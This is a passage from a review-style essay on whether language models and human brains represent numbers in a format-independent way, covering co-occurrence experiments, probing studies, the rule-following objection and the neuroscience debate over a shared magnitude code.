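If A is 1 and B is 0.001, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 lie at 7, 7.001 and 7.002, and each last digit has its own tight cluster. If B is 100 instead, they lie at 7, 107 and 207, while 8 and 18 lie at 8 and 108, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times along the line. A linear probe can divide a line into at most ten stretches, one for each digit, so here it gets at most 10.9 percent of the thousand numbers right. The spike is equally strong in both cases because its strength depends only on A. Trained networks can also have a strong spike without a recoverable last digit. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger spike at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a probe could not recover the last digit from it.

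The team then trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, removing a different kind of information about numbers each time. The table gives the probe scores for the last digit, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A score of 85.4 corresponds to about 87 percent correct.

| Training condition | What the model can no longer learn from | Mod-10 score |
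|---|---|---|
| Original text | Nothing removed | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | Some relations between nearby numbers | 77.2 |
| One number per sequence | All relations between nearby numbers | 45.0 |
| Windows of two tokens | Everything except the neighbouring token | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | The words that usually surround each number | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled at random | Everything except how common each number is | Chance |

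To swap the numbers, Fu and colleagues replaced those in each text with a run of numbers from elsewhere in the collection. This kept the number sequences realistic, but "12" no longer came before "months" more often than other numbers did. To resample the numbers, they drew each one independently according to its overall frequency. The spikes were nearly identical in all these conditions, so frequency alone can produce them. A usable last-digit feature requires more than frequency, because it draws on both the surrounding words and the other numbers nearby.

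This is good evidence that co-occurrence shapes number features, but co-occurrence here includes more than counts of word pairs. A word2vec model reached only 29.3 on the original text. The transformer reached 45.0 with a single number per sequence, so it must have learned more from the words around each number than word2vec did.

The remainders that the models learned also reflect the way people write numbers. The model trained on the original text scored 96.1 for telling odd from even and 63.5 for remainders after division by 5, but close to chance for 3, 7 and 9. Ten is more important than seven only because of decimal notation, not because of anything about quantity. When Fu and colleagues trained networks on addition in base 15, they learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead. DeepSeek-V3, the largest pretrained model at 671 billion parameters, fits this explanation less well. It scored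 84.4 for division by 7 and 92.0 for division by 9, although the last digit doesn't determine either remainder.

Networks trained only on sums of numbers with up to nine digits also developed near-perfect mod-2, mod-5 and mod-10 features. The vocabulary split those numbers into three-digit tokens, so the networks had to work out each part of a sum separately. Finding a mod-10 feature in a model therefore doesn't show whether the feature came from prose or from arithmetic.

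All these experiments use numbers written in digits and measure remainders rather than links between notations. If the words around "7" help determine where it lies relative to "17", they plausibly help determine where it lies relative to "seven" too, but the team did not test number words.

### Order from the same statistics

The toy example has no order, but Karkada and colleagues show that co-occurrence can be enough to produce an ordered number line inside a model. In text, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January, for example, appears with February more than with June. In the table of associations for the twelve months, each row is therefore the row above it shifted by one place.

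The main patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves gives month m the coordinates

(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)),

up to a scaling factor, which places the months on a circle in calendar order. Faster waves add ripples to the circle. For a sequence with two ends, such as the years of history, similar reasoning gives an open curve, and a linear probe can read the year from it. The team found the predicted shapes both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of a large language model.

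A probe can therefore recover order, or even approximate position, from structure that comes from pair counts. Applying this to quantities takes some care because the team's experiments concerned time and geography, and a year is a position in time, not an amount. The theory also assumes that no point in the sequence stands out from the others, but round numbers do.

Karkada and colleagues also separated first-order from second-order co-occurrence. They deleted every association between two months from a table for 25,000 words and recomputed the embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so other words provide enough information to recover the order of the months. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. The team's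 explanation is that a hidden variable, the time of year, affects many words at once, so deleting a few entries in the table hardly matters.

Another experiment counts against a purely first-order explanation. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) used speech addressed to children, with two tokens for each word, one for the object in the scene and one for the spoken word. Early in training, the link between the two tokens was stronger for words whose tokens appeared together more often. Later the link kept improving in ways that these co-occurrence counts did not explain. Second-order co-occurrence, or something richer, could account for the later improvement.

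### The parallel with the asemantic route

Co-occurrence would give a language model something like the asemantic route, the direct link between digits and words in the triple-code model.

Converting digits into words doesn't require representing quantity. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) studies a network that receives the digits of a number such as 42017 and has to write "forty two thousand seventeen". The network's vocabulary contains only the ten digits, the necessary English words and a few special symbols, and one of its training sets has just 300 numbers. Rules about position are enough to do this task perfectly. For example, a 4 in the ten-thousands place becomes "forty", and a 0 becomes nothing. A network could follow such rules without representing that 42017 is larger than 9.

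Brain injuries affected understanding of quantity and reading of numbers separately in Dehaene's patients, which suggests a way to test whether a model has a separate route of this kind. Researchers could remove information about size from a model's hidden states and check whether the model still converts "5" into "five", then try the reverse. If each ability survived the loss of the other, the model would have something like two routes.

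The comparison isn't exact. In the triple-code model, digits and words have separate codes with a link between them, whereas second-order co-occurrence makes their representations overlap. People probably learn the link largely from explicit pairing, as when a teacher points to a digit and names it, while a model can learn it from shared contexts. Most importantly, people who use the asemantic route also have a magnitude code, so showing that a model links symbols directly wouldn't rule out that it also represents quantity. Some of the human effects that psychologists attribute to magnitude may come partly from language statistics.

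### Alignment without direct pairing

Defenders of a number concept can reply that representations sometimes align even when symbols never appear together, as in Riemenschneider and Frank's invented languages and in experiments with human languages. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, found that what a model learned in one language carried over to another even if the two shared no vocabulary and the texts came from very different domains. The model only had to use some of the same upper-layer parameters for both languages.

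In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much direct pairing contributes. They trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English plus French, German or Spanish, with and without the roughly 2 percent of documents that mix languages. Removing those documents cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that contained translations raised it to 20.2.

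Removing the mixed documents affected the models' representations of words more than those of sentences. In a middle layer, the researchers could match a sentence with its translation 92.5 percent of the time without the mixed documents, compared with 93.7 percent with them. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7 to 55.1 percent. The word figures are the relevant ones for "5" and "five", and they suggest that phrases such as "five (5) days" strengthen the link but that much of it would survive without them. The experiment removed most of the first-order co-occurrence between languages but left much of the second-order kind. These languages still had many neighbours in common because they use the same alphabet and the models had a single vocabulary for both.

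In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared separate models, each trained on one language. Their similarity measure, which ignores rotation and equals 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 for mismatched ones. With a suitable rotation, they could insert an English model's hidden state into a German model and usually change its answer to a question about a capital city. But they needed translated sentences to find the rotation. The models' representations had much the same shape but did not use the same directions. A cross-format feature requires the same direction, so a similar shape for digits and number words would not be enough to produce one.

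In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) tested whether shared structure alone can align symbols. They made two copies of English with separate vocabularies and wrote each training sequence entirely in one copy. The copies had identical structure, so a model could learn the same concepts from either. Yet when each copy supplied half the text, the embeddings of corresponding tokens had an average similarity of only 0.02. The model also predicted text less well than one trained on half as much ordinary English.

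In the earlier experiment with twin tokens, a model of the same size trained on the same amount of text reached a similarity of about 0.8. The main difference is that those twins appeared side by side and among the same neighbours. At this scale, identical structure without shared contexts produced almost no alignment, which favours the co-occurrence explanation, but larger models might behave differently. When one copy of English made up 90 percent of the text, the similarity rose to 0.28, and the benefit of this imbalance grew with model size and longer training.

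### Training on separated notations

A direct test would be to train a model on text in which digits and number words never appear in the same window or with the same neighbouring words. Researchers would first rewrite the training text so that each document used only digits or only number words. This would remove first-order co-occurrence, but "minutes" would still follow both "5" and "five". They would then remove these shared neighbours, most simply by giving the number-word documents a separate copy of the rest of the vocabulary. Whether "5" and "five" still aligned would help distinguish between the competing explanations.

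| Source of the alignment | Separate windows, common contexts | Separate windows and contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct pairing | Disappears | Disappears |
| Shared contexts | Survives | Disappears |
| Relations between numbers | Survives | Survives if the text settles which number is which |

To measure alignment, researchers could train a probe on digits and apply it to number words, then copy a feature from one notation into the other and check the model's output. They would also need to test synonym pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" for comparison. If these pairs aligned as well as "5" and "five" under the same separation, the result would be little evidence of anything specific to numbers.

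The content of the two halves also matters. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) compared languages that differed only in script and found that transfer between them was best when the model was trained on the same content in both. If the documents with digits covered sport and those with number words were novels, the features might fail to align because the subjects differed. The experiment should therefore include versions with matching content and versions with different content, and vary the proportions of the two notations.

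No published study appears to have done this. In the closest study, *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a model could discover zero. They converted the numbers below one million in a large web collection into words, except in common dates and times, and removed texts that still contained mathematical symbols. They trained a model the size of GPT-2 on the result and then taught it arithmetic in digits. The model could not solve problems with zero until it had seen some examples, but it needed about half as many as a model with no language training.

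Knowledge of number words may have carried over to the digits, or language training may simply have been a better starting point for learning anything. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because Zeng and colleagues did not compare how the model represented "5" and "five". They also leave open whether the model drew on words such as "nothing" when it learned to use 0. Comparing the two notations in their model before and after the arithmetic training would be an easy first step towards the full experiment.

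## The case that text statistics can amount to a quantity concept

Separating digits from number words during training would show where the alignment between "5" and "five" comes from, but not whether the aligned features amount to a concept of quantity, because a concept can have a statistical origin. A model might learn from text alone that 5 follows 4, exceeds 3 and is half of 10. If grasping such relations is enough to have the concept of five, a model could acquire that concept from text statistics.

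On this view, the statistics must carry enough relations to fix what each numeral stands for. Order alone is not enough, because the letters of the alphabet have an order but don't stand for quantities. Sums rule out the alphabet, but they don't fix the unit, because every sum stays true if all the numbers are doubled. This was also true in Riemenschneider and Frank's experiment, but their numbers wrapped around, so comparisons were enough to rule out doubling. Ordinary numbers don't wrap around, so doubling them keeps every comparison true as well. Multiplication rules out doubling, because "2 × 3 = 6" would become "4 × 6 = 12", which is false. The fact that no whole number lies between 3 and 4 also rules it out, because 7 lies between 6 and 8. Ordinary text contains sums, comparisons, products and counts, so in principle it has enough information to fix what each numeral stands for.

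### Number as a role

The case rests on conceptual role semantics, the theory that a term's meaning lies largely in its relations to other terms. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply this theory to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. One of their examples is the equation "force equals mass times acceleration". Most people can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but the equation means something to them because each term constrains the others.

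Numbers suit the theory unusually well. People see five apples or five chairs but never the number five, and structuralist philosophers of mathematics hold that a number is only a position in a structure. Piantadosi and Hill point to Church encoding, a technique from mathematical logic in which one system reproduces the behaviour of another. For numbers, the symbol for three is an instruction to apply any given operation three times. Adding 2 and 3 means applying the operation twice and then three more times, for a total of five. The symbol stands for three because of what happens when it combines with other symbols, not because it resembles three things. By the same reasoning, a pattern in a model's hidden states would represent five if the model's computations used it as five, for example by combining it with the pattern for three to get eight.

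Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to one another, so we cannot determine what a model's states mean from its training data. If they are right, a model that learned about numbers from co-occurrence could still have a number concept. Correct answers would not show that it has one, because a model could produce them without the right internal relations.

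Piantadosi and Hill expect text to preserve these relations because human concepts produced the text. Physicists can infer gravity from the Moon's movements for a similar reason. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a mathematical result that a record of one measurement over time is sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of a dynamical system with many dimensions. By analogy, text might be such a record of human thought, but the result does not establish that thought can be recovered from text.

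### The link to things counted

The main objection is that symbols need a link to things in the world. Piantadosi and Hill discuss Bender and Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people. It can talk about coconuts but cannot pick one out. In the number version, the octopus correctly replies "five" to "three plus two" but cannot tell which pile contains five coconuts.

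Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference is one optional part of a word's role. "Justice" doesn't refer to an object, and "perpetual motion machine" can't, but both are meaningful. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut". Their reply is less convincing for small numbers than for justice, because people constantly apply "five" to sets, and someone who couldn't do so would be missing a central part of its meaning.

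*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other replies in its review of the debate. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that speakers can refer to things they have never encountered, such as the Andromeda galaxy, because they belong to a community that uses the word. A model trained on that community's text might inherit the reference. This argument works well for "trillion", since nobody has counted out a trillion objects, but less well for "five", which people experience directly. Pavlick argues that researchers should examine whether a model's representations have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

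A further reply applies to number but not to coconuts, because text itself contains sets. The phrase "three colours: red, green and blue" puts a number word next to three items. A model trained only on text is therefore exposed to things it could count, although they are all words. This narrows the gap but does not close it, and whether models can extend number to dots and pictures is an empirical question.

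Carey and Barner (2019), in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, argue that children first build integer concepts on representations of small sets, not on approximate magnitudes. If they are right, a link to particular sets matters early in human learning, which strengthens the objection. But it would also mean that the human integer concept doesn't start from a magnitude scale, and that finding a humanlike scale in a model isn't good evidence that the model has an integer concept.

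### The same arrangement in different places

If meaning lies in relations, the hidden states for "5" and "five" can differ, as long as each has the corresponding position among the hidden states for numbers in its own notation. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) similarly argue in *The Representational Geometry of Number* that a model shares the pattern of relations between numbers across situations, while the representations of the individual numbers change.

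They studied the numbers 1 to 9, written as digits and as English words, in four models: BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, a version with further training on mathematics. For each task, they wrote five sentences that used a number in that context. The tasks covered quantities of objects, larger-or-smaller comparisons, addition, multiplication, odd and even numbers, primes, and the number before or after another. They mainly used the number token's hidden states from about three-quarters of the way through each model.

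| Analysis | Notations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional maps | Digits and words | Distinct regions, with near-parallel layouts |
| Direction separating odd from even | Digits and words | The same separation in both notations |
| Distance, size and ratio effects | Digits | Mostly present, but the size effect varies by task in Qwen2.5-Math |
| Procrustes disparity between tasks | Digits | About 0.010, against 0.077 to 0.273 for shuffled numbers |
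| Subspace overlap between tasks | Digits | Usually below 0.2 |
| Canonical correlation between tasks | Digits | Usually 0.80 to 0.90 |

Procrustes analysis takes two sets of points and moves, rotates and uniformly resizes one of them to fit the other as closely as possible. The disparity is the mismatch that remains:

disparity = minimum of ‖sXR + t − Y‖²,

where X and Y are the two sets, s is the change of size, R the rotation and t the shift. A low value is not impressive in itself. If all nine numbers were equally far apart, a rotation could fit them perfectly in any order, even with 2 matched to 9. The comparison with shuffled numbers is therefore essential, and it shows that the fit depends on matching each number with itself.

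The other two measures explain why Hu and colleagues conclude that the tasks share relations. Subspace overlap measures how much of the variation in one task's hidden states lies along the main directions of variation in another's. It was low even for the most closely related pair, the number before and the number after, at 0.36 to 0.42. Canonical correlation measures how closely weighted combinations of directions in each task can rise and fall together, and it was high. The tasks seem to use different directions for similar arrangements, much as two maps of a city can show the same streets with north pointing different ways. Hu and colleagues suggest that separate directions keep the tasks from interfering with each other.

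The canonical correlations need some caution because they can be high by chance when there are many directions and few examples. The team reports a shuffled comparison for the Procrustes fit but not for these correlations.

A larger gap is in the evidence that digits and number words have the same arrangement, which comes mainly from looking at the two-dimensional maps. The three strongest numerical results compare tasks using only digits. One mapping method, t-SNE, keeps close neighbours together but can distort larger distances and directions, so lines that are parallel on its maps may not be parallel in the hidden states. The other method preserves directions better, but its two dimensions captured only a limited part of the variation. The team could fill the gap by fitting the nine digits to the nine words within each task and comparing that fit with one using shuffled words.

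A cross-format feature requires the two arrangements to share directions, so a rotated copy with identical relations would not be enough. The near-parallel maps suggest that the words are shifted by a roughly constant amount, which would preserve the directions. The odd-even direction also supports a shift, since it separated odd from even numbers in both notations. It was nearly perpendicular to the direction for size, at 88.8 degrees.

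Hu and colleagues find the distance, size and ratio effects by treating the similarity between two numbers' hidden states as a stand-in for the time a person would take to compare them. They write in one sentence that comparison time increases with distance, which is the reverse of the distance effect. Their own example, in which people compare 1 and 9 faster than 1 and 2, is correct, so the sentence looks like a slip that does not affect the results.

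In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how strongly individual neurons responded to different numbers and compared the response curves for digits and words. They focused on neurons that respond most to one mid-range number and less to smaller and larger ones. In Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the curves for the two notations had correlations of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The extra agreement is therefore real but partial, and it was weaker in Qwen models.

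### How word frequencies could produce a number scale

The human magnitude code represents small numbers more precisely than large ones. Text statistics could produce the same pattern, because small numbers appear in text more often and, according to efficient coding theory, a limited system should devote most precision to the inputs it receives most often.

Suppose a system places each number s at a position f(s) on an internal scale, and can distinguish two numbers if their positions differ by at least a fixed step, δ. The slope f′(s) measures how much room the scale gives to numbers around s. The scale has a fixed total length, so giving more room to small numbers leaves less for large ones.

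Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, derived the best allocation for a group of neurons with a limited number of cells and a limited rate of firing. To transmit as much information as possible, the density of cells should be proportional to p(s), the frequency of each value. On the internal scale, this means

f′(s) ∝ p(s).

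If frequency falls as 1/s, then 10 is ten times as common as 100, and

f′(s) ∝ 1/s, so f(s) = log s,

apart from constants that set the scale's units and starting point. The smallest noticeable difference, Δs, is the one that covers a step of δ:

f′(s) × Δs ≈ δ, so Δs ∝ s.

A system that can barely distinguish 12 from 10 can therefore barely distinguish 120 from 100, which means its Weber fraction is constant. This derivation uses only a frequency distribution and a limit on precision, so a network trained on text could in principle acquire a humanlike scale without anything resembling a human brain.

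If the frequencies fall as 1/s^a, the predicted noticeable difference grows as s^a. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured an exponent of 0.77 in web text. With that exponent, going from 10 to 1,000 would make the noticeable difference about 35 times larger instead of 100 times, and the Weber fraction would fall to about a third of its starting value. However, the distances Cacioli found between hidden states were closer to logarithmic than this exponent would imply.

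The derivation also assumes that the system already represents the numbers in order. Frequency can determine how far apart 5 and 6 should be, but not that 6 comes after 5. The order would have to come from another source, such as the co-occurrence patterns that Karkada and colleagues found for months and years. Together, the two kinds of statistics could produce an ordered scale with the right spacing.

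It is less clear whether language models satisfy the other assumptions. They are trained to predict the next token, and transmitting the most information about size may not be the best way to do that. They have limited capacity, but no equivalent of the limit on how much a neuron can fire. Wu, Zhao and Chen treat efficient coding as an account of optimal coding that the models follow only in part. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, found that the spread of the models' hidden states decreases for larger numbers, whereas people's estimates become more variable.

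Human precision also depends on the range of numbers and the task. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026) had people estimate and compare numbers of items drawn from narrower or wider ranges. People became less precise as the range widened, though less than proportionally, and the change differed between the two tasks. This is consistent with a system that balances the reward for precision against the resources it requires. A trained model has fixed weights, so any similar adjustment would have to happen in its hidden states as it reads the prompt. Researchers could test for this adjustment by changing the range of numbers in the prompt.

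People may not get their scale from text. *Evidence for a Low Number Prior in Children's Intuitive Number Sense* reports that both children and adults expect small numbers, in line with how often small groups of objects occur in natural scenes. A model and a person could therefore arrive at similar scales from different evidence. The similarity in how they represent size would be real, but it would not show that the model had learned the human scale from human writing.

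### The rule-following objection

All these arguments rely on relations that a model learns from a finite amount of text. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, object that finite use never determines a single rule. They draw on the philosopher Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. The answer seems to be 125. But everything this person has done so far also fits another function, which Kripke called "quus":

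x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Nothing in the person's past use of "plus" shows that it meant addition instead of quus. Appealing to a disposition to add does not help, because the same past behaviour fits a disposition to quadd. The conceptual-role view has the same problem, since a model that has learned every numerical relation in its training text could still extend those relations in countless ways.

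Barman and colleagues looked for such failures by training models to add numbers up to a certain length and testing them on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of sums the models got entirely right. "Number features" means the team added explicit numerical information to the token embeddings and trained the hidden states to carry it. "Column positions" means the model received information about which digits line up.

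| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| With number features | 15 digits | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With column positions | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| With number features | 30 digits | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

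The models had learned a function that matched addition on familiar lengths but diverged from it on slightly longer ones, which is close to a real case of quus. In Llama-3.2-1B, the added number features raised a probe's accuracy for the last digit of the sum from 12.7 to 84.8 percent, but the model still failed on sums three or four digits longer than its training examples. A model can therefore have a clear mod-10 feature and still have a very limited grasp of addition.

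Barman and colleagues also gave models a procedure for adding one column at a time and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 percent with five-digit numbers to 39 percent with 35-digit numbers. Even at five digits, it followed the procedure correctly for only 24 of its 90 correct sums. For 55,900 + 40,560, its written steps led to 100,000, but it gave the correct answer, 96,460. It evidently had another way of getting the answer, so its written steps are a poor guide to what it had learned about addition.

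The philosophical argument applies to people as much as to models, because people too have done only finitely many sums. Kripke's own solution is that a community corrects its members' use of "plus". Barman and colleagues reply that a model tested on a benchmark isn't held to the rule by any such ongoing practice. That may be a reason to deny that the model follows a norm, but it doesn't show that the model's internal representation of number differs from a person's.

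The experiments are a more specific challenge, but they support only limited conclusions. Longer sums test both knowledge of the rule and the ability to handle long numerals, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate the two. The models were also much weaker than the best of 2026, and the team turned off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode in the tests with an explicit procedure. The success of column positions suggests that part of the problem is keeping track of digits.

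A model that fails at 33-digit addition could also still know how large five is, as a person could. Piantadosi and Hill regard meaning as a matter of degree, since people had a concept of water before they knew its chemistry and enriched it later. A model could likewise have part of five's conceptual role, including its place in the order of numbers and its sums with small numbers, without a general rule for addition. The main open question for the conceptual-role argument is how much of that role a concept of quantity requires.

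## Whether the human number code is itself independent of format

One way to decide how much a model's number representations should be shared across notations is to measure how much people's are. Psychologists have disagreed about how much people share for more than thirty years. In the triple-code model, people use one magnitude code for digits, words and dots. In a rival theory, they use a single code for all number tasks, and in another, they have no common code.

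### One code or many

The neuropsychologist Michael McCloskey proposed the single-code theory. *Arithmetic Memory Is Modality Specific* (Myers and Szücs, 2015) describes its three parts as a comprehension system that converts every notation into one abstract form, a calculation system that works on that form, and a production system that turns the result back into digits or words. The theory has no asemantic route, or route that bypasses meaning, because even reading "5" aloud passes through the abstract code. Defenders of a number concept in transformers favour a similar three-stage picture of the model.

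McCloskey's evidence came from people with brain damage. Some could pick the right answer to a sum from a list but could not say or write it, while others could produce answers but not recognize them. Both groups could evidently calculate, so McCloskey inferred that calculation is separate from input and output. One patient could judge which number was larger when the numbers were written as digits but not as words, and another showed the reverse. McCloskey took this to mean that each could no longer translate one notation into a common code. Myers and Szücs object that the tests mostly measured whether patients recognized numerals, not whether they understood them.

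Campbell and Clark drew the opposite conclusion from the same patients' reading errors. A wrong answer was more likely if it resembled the right one in several respects, such as how the digits looked, how close the numbers were in value, and whether both were odd or even. If people convert each numeral into an abstract code before finding the word for it, the look of the digits should no longer matter by the time they speak. In Campbell and Clark's encoding-complex theory, people have a network of notation-specific codes that activate one another, and each code can support understanding, calculation and speech. The errors don't rule out McCloskey's theory, though, since someone who misreads a 3 as an 8 at the first stage will also give a wrong answer that looks like the right one.

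Reaction times offer a cleaner test of whether digits and number words share a single magnitude code. Suppose people take 450 milliseconds to compare two digits that are far apart in value and 500 for two that are close. Number words take longer to read, so the times for words might be 550 and 600. The difference between close and far pairs, called the distance effect, is 50 milliseconds in both notations, as a single code predicts. If the times for words were instead 550 and 650, the distance effect would depend on the notation. This statistical interaction would be harder to explain with one code. Dehaene's model predicts no interaction when people compare sizes, but allows notation to matter in arithmetic, where people also use the verbal code.

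Myers and Szücs looked for effects of notation in memory. Their participants saw a number from 1 to 9, which then disappeared. A second number appeared with a proposed total, and participants judged whether the total was correct. If people store the first number in an abstract code, its notation should make no difference. But whenever the second number was a digit, response times depended on the first number's notation. This counts against McCloskey's theory more than Dehaene's, because Dehaene's allows someone who has just read "five" to keep the word in mind and add using memorized facts.

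### The case against an abstract parietal code

By the 2000s, most researchers placed the magnitude code in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, and believed that the neurons there responded to quantity in any notation. In *Numerical representation in the parietal lobes*, Cohen Kadosh and Walsh (2009) argue instead that different neurons represent the size of "7" and "SEVEN", even though both groups support the judgement that seven is larger than six.

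Their first objection is that the consensus relied on experiments that found no difference between notations, and an experiment that is too small or too crude can miss a difference. Brain scans are crude because a voxel, their smallest unit, contains about 1.25 million neurons, so digits and words can activate the same voxel through different cells. The task can also make the code appear shared. People usually respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large ones with the right, which psychologists call the SNARC effect. In one experiment, the effect appeared when people imagined the numbers as distances on a ruler and reversed when they imagined them as hours on a clock, where the small numbers are on the right. If people can rearrange numbers to suit a task, they might also link notations only when a task requires it.

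Cohen Kadosh and Walsh therefore give most weight to tasks in which quantity is irrelevant. In one, Japanese readers judged which of two numerals was physically larger. The numerals' values interfered with this judgement when the numerals were written as digits or in kanji (characters that stand for whole words), but not when they were written in kana (characters that spell out sounds).

They also cite a study of the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words, who placed numbers from 1 to 10 on a line. More educated adults spaced Portuguese number words evenly but crowded the larger numbers together when they heard Mundurucu words or saw dots. "Quatro" and "ebadipdip" both mean four, so adults who used a single code for both words should have put them in the same place.

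In their most direct experiment, participants watched the digit 7 for 45 seconds and then judged whether two numerals looked the same while magnetic pulses disrupted the left intraparietal sulcus. Such pulses mainly affect neurons that recent activity has made less excitable. Here the pulses changed response times for digits, most for 7 and less for numbers further from it, but not for number words. When participants had watched a number word instead, the pulses changed response times only for words.

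Cohen Kadosh and Walsh conclude that the brain first represents quantity separately for each notation, quickly and automatically. They think a shared code comes later, if at all, when a person deliberately connects the notations, a process that involves the prefrontal cortex.

### The published replies

In a reply printed with the article, Dehaene disputes this two-stage account. Naccache and Dehaene flashed a number too briefly for participants to notice, then showed a second number. Activity in the intraparietal sulcus was lower when the two had the same value, whether they were both digits, both words or one of each. If only deliberate effort linked notations, a number that people did not consciously see should have had no effect across notations. Dehaene attributes most of the notation effects to reading speed, practice and precision. Digits reach the magnitude code faster than words,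 and learning symbols may make the code itself more precise.

In another reply, Piazza and Izard question Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's definition of an abstract code, which requires neurons that are insensitive to notation. But the same neurons could respond to both dots and digits, with finer tuning for digits, or two groups of neurons could be so strongly connected that together they form a common code.

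A feature in a language model combines many values, so it can be shared across notations even when each value depends on notation. The same is possible with neurons. Suppose one neuron fires at a rate of q + d and another at q − d, where q is the quantity and d is 1 for digits and −1 for words. The rates are 6 and 4 for the digit 5, and 4 and 6 for the word "five". Both neurons are sensitive to notation, but their average is 5 in either case. This code is not abstract by Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's definition, but in a language model the average would count as a cross-format feature.

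In a third reply, Pesenti and Andres distinguish a code that several notations share from an abstract one. They argue that a mental number line that squeezes large numbers together has the properties of a spatial scale, so it is not abstract even if every notation leads to it. They also dispute the experiment with magnetic pulses, because looking at the digit 7 for 45 seconds could have changed the path from digits to a common code without changing the code itself.

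The replies weaken the claim that any effect of notation disproves a shared code. However, they do not answer the objections to McCloskey's strict version of the shared code, in which notation should stop mattering once a person has read the number.

### Adaptation and decoding in the brain

Dots are a harder test than words, because people cannot link a set of dots to "5" just by learning which symbols go together. In *A magnitude code common to numerosities and number symbols*, Piazza and Dehaene (2007) tested the link between dots and digits using adaptation, the drop in the brain's response when a stimulus repeats. Participants watched either dots or digits showing similar quantities, such as 17, 18 and 19, until the response fell. Then a new quantity appeared in the same notation or the other one. The response in the intraparietal sulcus recovered more for a distant number, such as 50,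 than for a near one, such as 20, whether or not the notation had changed. They concluded that dots, digits and words share an approximate code.

Cohen Kadosh and Walsh read the same data differently. In the left hemisphere, the effect of distance on the recovery depended on the notation. The participants had also been shown sample dot patterns with their approximate values beforehand and told to attend to quantity, so some may have named the quantities to themselves. In Cohen Kadosh's own adaptation study with digits and words, the dependence on notation appeared in the right hemisphere instead, where the response fell only when a digit followed a digit. The two studies used different notations, but they found the interaction in different hemispheres, which makes it hard to build a theory on either result.

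Decoders, which are classifiers trained on patterns of brain activity, are a closer parallel to probes in language models. If a decoder trained to recognize numbers from the patterns for digits also works on the patterns for dots, the two must have something in common. Eger and colleagues tested this in *Deciphering cortical number coding from human brain activity patterns* (2009). A decoder trained on digits predicted the number of dots better than chance, but one trained on dots could not predict digits. Researchers cite the study on both sides of the debate, perhaps because of this asymmetry. Dehaene's reply uses it as evidence for a shared code, while Rączy, Czarnecka and colleagues (2020), in *Tactile to visual number priming in the left intraparietal cortex*, list it among the failures to decode across formats.

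In Live Science's *Scientists See Numbers Inside People's Heads*, Eger said that the patterns for dots were easier to tell apart than those for digits. More neurons may respond to numbers of objects than to digits, as the representation of numbers of objects evolved earlier.

Later decoding studies gave less support to a shared code. Bulthé and colleagues (2014) could decode numbers within each format, but their decoders did not transfer between dots and digits in either direction, as Rączy and colleagues report. Lyons, Ansari and Beilock (2015) found that the intraparietal sulcus responds to both formats but represents them differently. Other teams have since reported successful transfer, so decoding studies have not settled whether the code is shared.

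Recordings from single neurons avoid the problem that each voxel combines signals from many neurons. In *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (2018), Kutter and colleagues recorded from patients awaiting epilepsy surgery as the patients did simple sums. One group of neurons responded to particular numbers of dots and another to particular digits, and the groups did not overlap. But the electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory, so the result doesn't show how the parietal lobe represents number.

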